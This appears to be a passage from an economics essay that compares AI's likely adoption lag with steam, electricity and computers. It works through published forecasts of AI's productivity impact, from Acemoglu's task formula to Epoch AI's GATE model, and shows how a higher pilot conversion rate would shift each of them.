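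Improvements arrive faster too. A factory owner had to buy and install a better motor, but a software company can give every customer a new model overnight. Unlike a motor, AI can also help with its own installation. For example, a coding agent can write much of the software that connects a language model to an old claims system.

These advantages make AI cheaper to obtain and connect, but they do less to change how companies organise work. Reorganising factories around electric motors took a long time even when engineers knew what to do. In 1904, most observers expected individual motors to become the usual system, but this only started to happen at the end of the First World War, about 15 years later. Some of that time was spent building power stations and redesigning tools, so it may overstate how long reorganisation takes. On the other hand, Damron found that factories with water power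 electrified less often than those with steam, probably because their owners had already invested heavily in dams and wheels. Old software and established routines could hold companies back in a similar way.

Changing laws and training staff may also take as long as they did with earlier technologies. American utilities expanded partly because political changes freed them from regulation by individual towns. An insurer that wants AI to refuse claims needs to know what its regulator will allow and who is liable for a wrongful refusal. It also needs staff who can spot the system's mistakes.

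Code has grown faster than software releases, which suggests that AI can speed up some of this work without removing every bottleneck. The lag between AI's invention and its wide use will therefore probably be much shorter than electricity's, but the lag between wide use and higher productivity may shrink less.

### How the choice of case moves the date

A forecaster who borrows a lag from history has to choose a case and a starting date for AI. The table uses two possible starts, 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

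| Historical case | Lag in years | Date for AI, from 2012 | Date for AI, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of individual motors, 1904–1919 | 15 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Electricity near early power plants, 1883–1900 | 17 | 2029 | 2039 |
| Computers since the microprocessor, 1971–1995 | 24 | 2036 | 2046 |
| Electricity across US manufacturing, 1883–1919 | 36 | 2048 | 2058 |
| Computers since their first business use, 1951–1995 | 44 | 2056 | 2066 |
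| Steam since Watt, 1769–1850 | 81 | 2093 | 2103 |

Forecasts with the same starting date differ by up to 66 years depending on which historical case they use, or by up to 29 years if steam is left out. The first row covers only one stage of electrification, so it suits a forecaster who thinks companies already have good enough AI and only need to reorganise. The steam row suits a forecaster who thinks today's models are like Watt's engine, useful in a few places but too costly or unreliable for most work.

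Whether steam or electricity is the better guide to AI depends on what is holding AI back. If stalled pilots mostly need a better model, the delay resembles steam's, though it could be much shorter because models are improving far faster than steam engines did. If companies must first redesign the work, electricity is the better guide.

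## What do forecasts of AI's economic impact assume about adoption?

Economists can roughly date AI's gains by assuming the same lag as steam or electricity. To estimate the size of the gains as well, they have to assume how much of the economy will use AI, and by when. Some use a single percentage, some use the speed at which earlier technologies spread, and some assume that AI takes over a task soon after it becomes able to do it. None of the forecasts below uses a pilot-to-production rate as an input.

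### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, produced the best-known low estimate, that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu splits the first part in two:

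gain ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving

About 20% of tasks are exposed, meaning that AI could do them or help with them. Firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and save a little over 14% of the cost on average:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

So AI affects only 4.6% of the economy's work, and the gain comes to 0.07 percentage points a year. If firms could profitably automate 50% of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the ten-year gain would be about 1.4%. If they could automate all of them, it would be 2.9%, still less than 0.3 points a year. A forecaster can get a much larger result from this formula only by assuming that AI can do more kinds of work or save more on each.

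### A percentage from computer vision

The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. The researchers identified 414 tasks in American businesses that this software might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be to take it over, estimated what a system that accurate would cost, and compared that cost with the wages it would save.

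One example is a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, or roughly $65,000 over five years after discounting. Building and maintaining a typical system for five years costs about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing. At that price, a bakery business would need more than 200 bakers to break even. Across all firms, 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to tasks that were worth automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* adds that 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, so cost ruled out far more of them than technical limits did.

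The percentage depends heavily on whether each firm has to pay for its own system:

| Assumption | Share of exposed pay worth automating | Ten-year gain in Acemoglu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% | 0.66% |
| Each firm builds its own, with free data and computing and little engineering | 49% | 1.4% |
| One system serves the whole economy | 88% | 2.5% |

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that shared systems would spread quickly, because a supplier would have to win over thousands of separate companies. But companies usually rent language models from a supplier that serves many customers, so the 23% may be too low for these models. Language models also carry over to new settings more easily than vision models do, as Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated the 23% at the costs of the time, while Acemoglu uses it for the next ten years, which is another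 reason to expect a higher figure. If systems became 50% cheaper every year, more than half of the exposed pay would be worth automating by about 2026, but if they became only 10% cheaper every year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

The figure may also be lower, because Acemoglu's estimate assumes that firms automate every task that is profitable within the decade, and companies often leave profitable changes undone. A follow-up study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), modeled firms that could automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It found that only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm built its own system. In Acemoglu's formula, 11% would give a gain of about 0.3%. Most of the savings came from partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the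 first. The proportion worth automating again rose sharply when firms could share a system.

No survey of pilots measures this percentage. Its denominator is the pay for every exposed task, including tasks nobody has tried to automate, while a conversion rate covers only pilots. Suppose the insurer spends $10 million a year on work that AI could do. It runs ten pilots, and the only one to succeed covers claims letters, which account for $5 million. Its conversion rate is 10%, but AI handles half of the exposed work. Another insurer with the same spending runs ten pilots on tasks that cost $100,000 a year each, and five succeed. Its conversion rate is 50%, but AI handles 5% of the exposed work.

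A conversion rate of 25% would be easy to confuse with Acemoglu's 23% because the numbers are so close. A forecaster who put 25% into the formula would get a plausible gain of 0.72%, and would then wrongly double the forecast if a later survey reported a conversion rate of 50%.

### The same formula with larger inputs

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also starts from Acemoglu's framework, but adds a timeline for adoption based on how comparable technologies spread in the past. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), the paper assumes that AI affects about 10% of GDP in the short run and 15% after two decades, and that savings on labour costs rise from 25% to 40%. Karger and colleagues report that it projects gains in productivity and GDP of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

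The inputs nearly reproduce both results if labour makes up about 60% of costs:

- by 2035: 10% × 25% × 60% = 1.5%
- by 2075: 15% × 40% × 60% = 3.6%

A 25% saving on labour is then a 15% saving on total cost, almost the same as Acemoglu's 14%. So the 2035 gain is more than twice Acemoglu's mainly because AI affects 10% of the economy instead of 4.6%.

AI's boost to growth shrinks once most of the adoption has happened. In the Penn Wharton results, AI adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth until 2035 and only about 0.05 points a year over the following four decades. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the boost from many innovations fades when everyone who wants the product has it, but lasts longer for general-purpose technologies and for tools that make invention itself easier, as the microscope did. Acemoglu's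 formula has no term for new inventions, so it would miss most of that later growth.

Some forecasters publish a range for different speeds of adoption. An OECD report described in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) gives slow, medium and fast scenarios for seven economies. An earlier OECD study, cited by Karger and colleagues, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries. Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe and expected total factor productivity to rise by 1.1% over five years, according to *Firm Data on AI*. Per year, that is about three times Acemoglu's estimate.

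In 2024, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel produced much higher estimates, which Karger and colleagues report as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year. The figure depends on how many tasks firms adopt AI for and how many they can profitably automate. One of Aghion and Bunel's methods uses a task formula like Acemoglu's, and another is based on the productivity booms that followed electricity and computers. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 14%, AI would have to affect about 35% of the economy's work to add even 0.5 points a year for a decade. Aghion and Bunel must therefore expect AI to affect far more work than Acemoglu expects, save more on that work, or both. They think the gains will probably be temporary unless AI can automate the search for new ideas.

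### Forecasts that begin once adoption is wide

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. Those ten years begin only after adoption is widespread, though people often quote the estimate as a forecast for the coming decade.

Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* reports that the two economists expected AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and to add 0.4 points to growth by 2034. This figure describes GDP growth in the early years, while their other figure describes labour productivity after wide adoption, which probably explains most of the difference. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Briggs said that a large effect on productivity would have to wait for "more significant uptake"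 in regular work.

Peng, a Goldman colleague, has since used the history of computers to argue for patience. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peng found four years of worse results after computers arrived, then four flat years, and no statistically significant gains until year eight. The productivity boom appeared in national data 15 years after personal computers went on sale. The same intervals, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would end in 2030 and 2037. The bank's official view remained that AI would "meaningfully boost productivity growth over the next decade".

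Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an estimate with an even simpler timetable. According to TIME, its researchers calculated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, assuming they were in full use within ten years. If the same total gain took 20 years to arrive, it would add about 0.9 points a year. The researchers used records of conversations with Claude to estimate how much time it saves, so their estimate is better evidence of the size of the gain than of how long adoption will take.

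### A model with no adoption curve

GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, produces far faster growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes the share of tasks that AI can do depend on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Below a threshold C₀, more compute automates nothing new. At a much higher level T, AI can do every task. In between,

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) ÷ log(T/C₀)

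where C is effective compute and f₀ is the share automated at the start. Suppose AI does 10% of tasks at the threshold, and full automation needs 100 million times as much compute. Each tenfold increase then automates about 11% of all tasks, and AI reaches 30% after a roughly 60-fold increase.

In the model, a single planner then assigns tasks to AI wherever the benefits exceed the costs. The planner also decides how much the world invests in chips, research and other equipment. Expanding chips and equipment quickly costs extra, which slows the process somewhat. But the model leaves out the work companies must do to adopt AI, such as running pilots, getting legal approval and retraining staff.

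Epoch AI reports that automation raises economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. When Potlogea and Ho added obstacles, including uncertain investors and workers who cannot move to new tasks, growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. These obstacles do not include the time firms need to learn to use AI, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that the model leaves out diffusion.

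GATE's standard settings predict growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model also calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in March that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to make $667 billion of capital investments in 2026, less than 3% of GATE's 2025 figure. Epoch AI advises readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. Its model is more useful for showing how strongly growth depends on what AI can do if adoption is nearly automatic.

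Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. The paper compares this case with GATE and similar models rather than with the mainstream estimates.

### The forecasts in one unit

To compare the forecasts, we need to convert labour productivity growth into total factor productivity growth. If equipment per hour grows as fast as output per hour, and capital receives 40% of income, total factor productivity growth is 60% of labour productivity growth. Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5 points become 0.9, and Anthropic's 1.8 become 1.1.

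| Forecast | Addition to total factor productivity growth (points a year) | Where the timing comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | A ten-year limit on what is profitable |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 2035 | 0.15 | An adoption curve based on earlier technologies |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, 2030 | About 0.2 | Judgement, often based on historical lags |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 | Historical analogy in one method, a task formula in the other |
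| Briggs and Kodnani | 0.9 | Ten years that begin after wide adoption |
| Anthropic | 1.1 | Full adoption within ten years |
| GATE | Adds 3–57 points to GDP growth | Growth in AI capability |

Much of the growth in GATE comes from adding "digital workers" and equipment, so its figure is not total factor productivity. Executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected a 1.4% labour productivity gain over three years, which is about 0.3 points a year by the same conversion.

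The economists' 0.2 points is the difference between the 1.2% total factor productivity growth they expected for 2030 and the recent rate of about 1%, and it may not all come from AI. When Karger and colleagues asked them to assume rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecasts rose to 2.0% for total factor productivity growth and 3.3% for GDP growth. For 2050, they were 2.5% and 3.5%. Even 3.5% is far below what GATE predicts with only 30% of tasks automated. The economists attributed their modest forecasts to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips, as well as slow diffusion.

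### Do the national statistics show an effect?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson estimated that productivity growth averaged about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. Growth therefore remained faster than in the 2010s but did not accelerate further.

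The 0.7-point acceleration began in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared and when investment in AI was still small, so AI probably didn't cause all of it. Syverson notes that more people were changing jobs and starting businesses at the time, which could have raised productivity. AI might have begun to contribute later. If AI had caused the whole acceleration, Acemoglu's forecast would already be far too low and Briggs and Kodnani's would look reasonable.

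Changes in who works can also raise average productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction, and to a sharp fall in temporary employment. Suppose 90 workers produce $100 an hour each and ten produce $50 each. If five of the ten leave, average output per hour rises by 2.5%, even though no individual worker produces more.

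AI can also raise GDP through construction. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if the insurer never rents any of its computers. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

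Comparing sectors avoids some of these problems, because AI should have helped most where firms use it most. For each sector, Syverson calculated how much more it contributed to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019, and compared this difference with the share of the sector's firms using AI in 2025. Sectors where more firms used AI had larger increases on average, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

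Retail had a large productivity gain but used little AI, and excluding retail more than doubles the correlation. Syverson warns against simply dropping it, since anyone can strengthen a result by removing the case that fits worst. Half of the later period also came before ChatGPT. Information and finance use a lot of AI, but their productivity may have been rising for other reasons, such as better ordinary software.

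Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy as of March, but it found gains of about 30% in two uses, according to Fortune. Both findings can be true if those two uses make up a small part of the economy's work.

These statistics are not yet enough to distinguish between most of the forecasts. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu forecasts would be hidden by normal fluctuations. The 1.5-percentage-point increase that Briggs and Kodnani forecast would be much easier to see, because it would raise growth from the 1.5% of the 2010s to about 3%, as in the computer boom of 1995–2004. Growth has not risen that much, but the ten-year period in their forecast may not have started yet.

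### If the conversion rate doubled

Suppose a reliable survey found that the conversion rate had risen from 25% to 50%, while companies started as many pilots as before, of the same kind. The number of new tools reaching production would double. To see what this does to productivity, assume that AI will eventually raise it by 10%, and that companies put a fixed fraction v of the remaining worthwhile tools into use each year. The gain after t years is

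10% × (1 − e^(−vt))

With v at 10% a year for the lower conversion rate and 20% for the higher one, the results are:

| Years from now | Gain with 25% conversion | Gain with 50% conversion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 8.6% | 9.8% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 0.5 |

The higher rate makes a large difference at first and almost none after 30 years. It also lowers growth later on. Between years 10 and 20, AI adds 2.3 points with the lower rate but 1.2 with the higher one, because at the higher rate companies have already adopted most of the worthwhile tools by then.

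This assumes that companies try again after a failed pilot. If pilots instead fail because AI can never do the work, a higher conversion rate could mean that AI can do a larger share of work, and the eventual gain would be larger too. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the rate rose before changing a long-run forecast.

The published forecasts would respond in different ways:

- **Acemoglu.** The 23% is an estimate of what is profitable, so it would not change. But the forecast assumes that firms adopt every profitable use within ten years. If they reached only 63% of that by year ten, as in the slower case above, the gain would be 0.42% instead of 0.66%. In the faster case it would be 0.57%. The difference is about 0.015 points a year.
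- **Penn Wharton Budget Model.** Faster conversion would be a reason to use a steeper adoption curve. The 1.5% gain could arrive before 2035, while the 3.7% for 2075 would hardly move.
- **Briggs and Kodnani.** The 1.5 points would stay the same, but the ten years could start sooner. If they began in 2027 instead of 2030, labour productivity would be about 11% higher by 2034 instead of about 6%. By 2040 the gain would be 16% in both cases.
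- **Anthropic.** Full adoption in five years instead of ten would double the annual gain to about 3.6 points, but only for five years.
- **Aghion and Bunel.** The historical method has no place for a conversion rate. The survey would only be a reason to wonder whether AI is spreading faster than electricity did.
- **Karger and colleagues' economists.** Those who expect slow diffusion should raise their forecasts for 2030. There is no formula to say by how much, and many of their other reasons would still apply.
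- **GATE.** Nothing would change, because the model already assumes that adoption follows capability almost automatically.

A forecaster could make GATE more realistic by adding a delay between what AI can do and what firms use it for. A five-year delay would postpone the early gains by about five years. It would also postpone the returns on AI investment, so the model's planner would probably invest less, which could delay the gains further.

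### Forecasts about capability and AI research

A forecast of what AI systems can do depends even less on ordinary firms. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation or integration problems could delay real-world use. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They would have no reason to raise that estimate if insurers' legal departments approved twice as many pilots. They would have a small reason if pilots succeeded more often because the models made fewer mistakes, though testing the models directly would provide better evidence.

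The same is true of forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research. Potlogea and Ho describe some researchers' view that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly without more chips or rapid economic growth. This would require only that a few laboratories use AI well. They build the models, employ people who know how to use them, and can test many improvements on their own computers. A survey of 3,000 executives might not include anyone from these laboratories. A 25% conversion rate among ordinary companies is roughly as likely if AI research is about to accelerate as if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

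Ordinary firms still matter in one way, because much of the money that laboratories spend on chips comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. If disappointing pilots cut that money, progress could slow, though GATE's formula suggests that the effect would be modest unless the cut were very large. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 11% of tasks, so halving effective compute would lower the share of tasks that AI can do by about 3 percentage points, and cutting it by 90% would lower the share by about 11 points.
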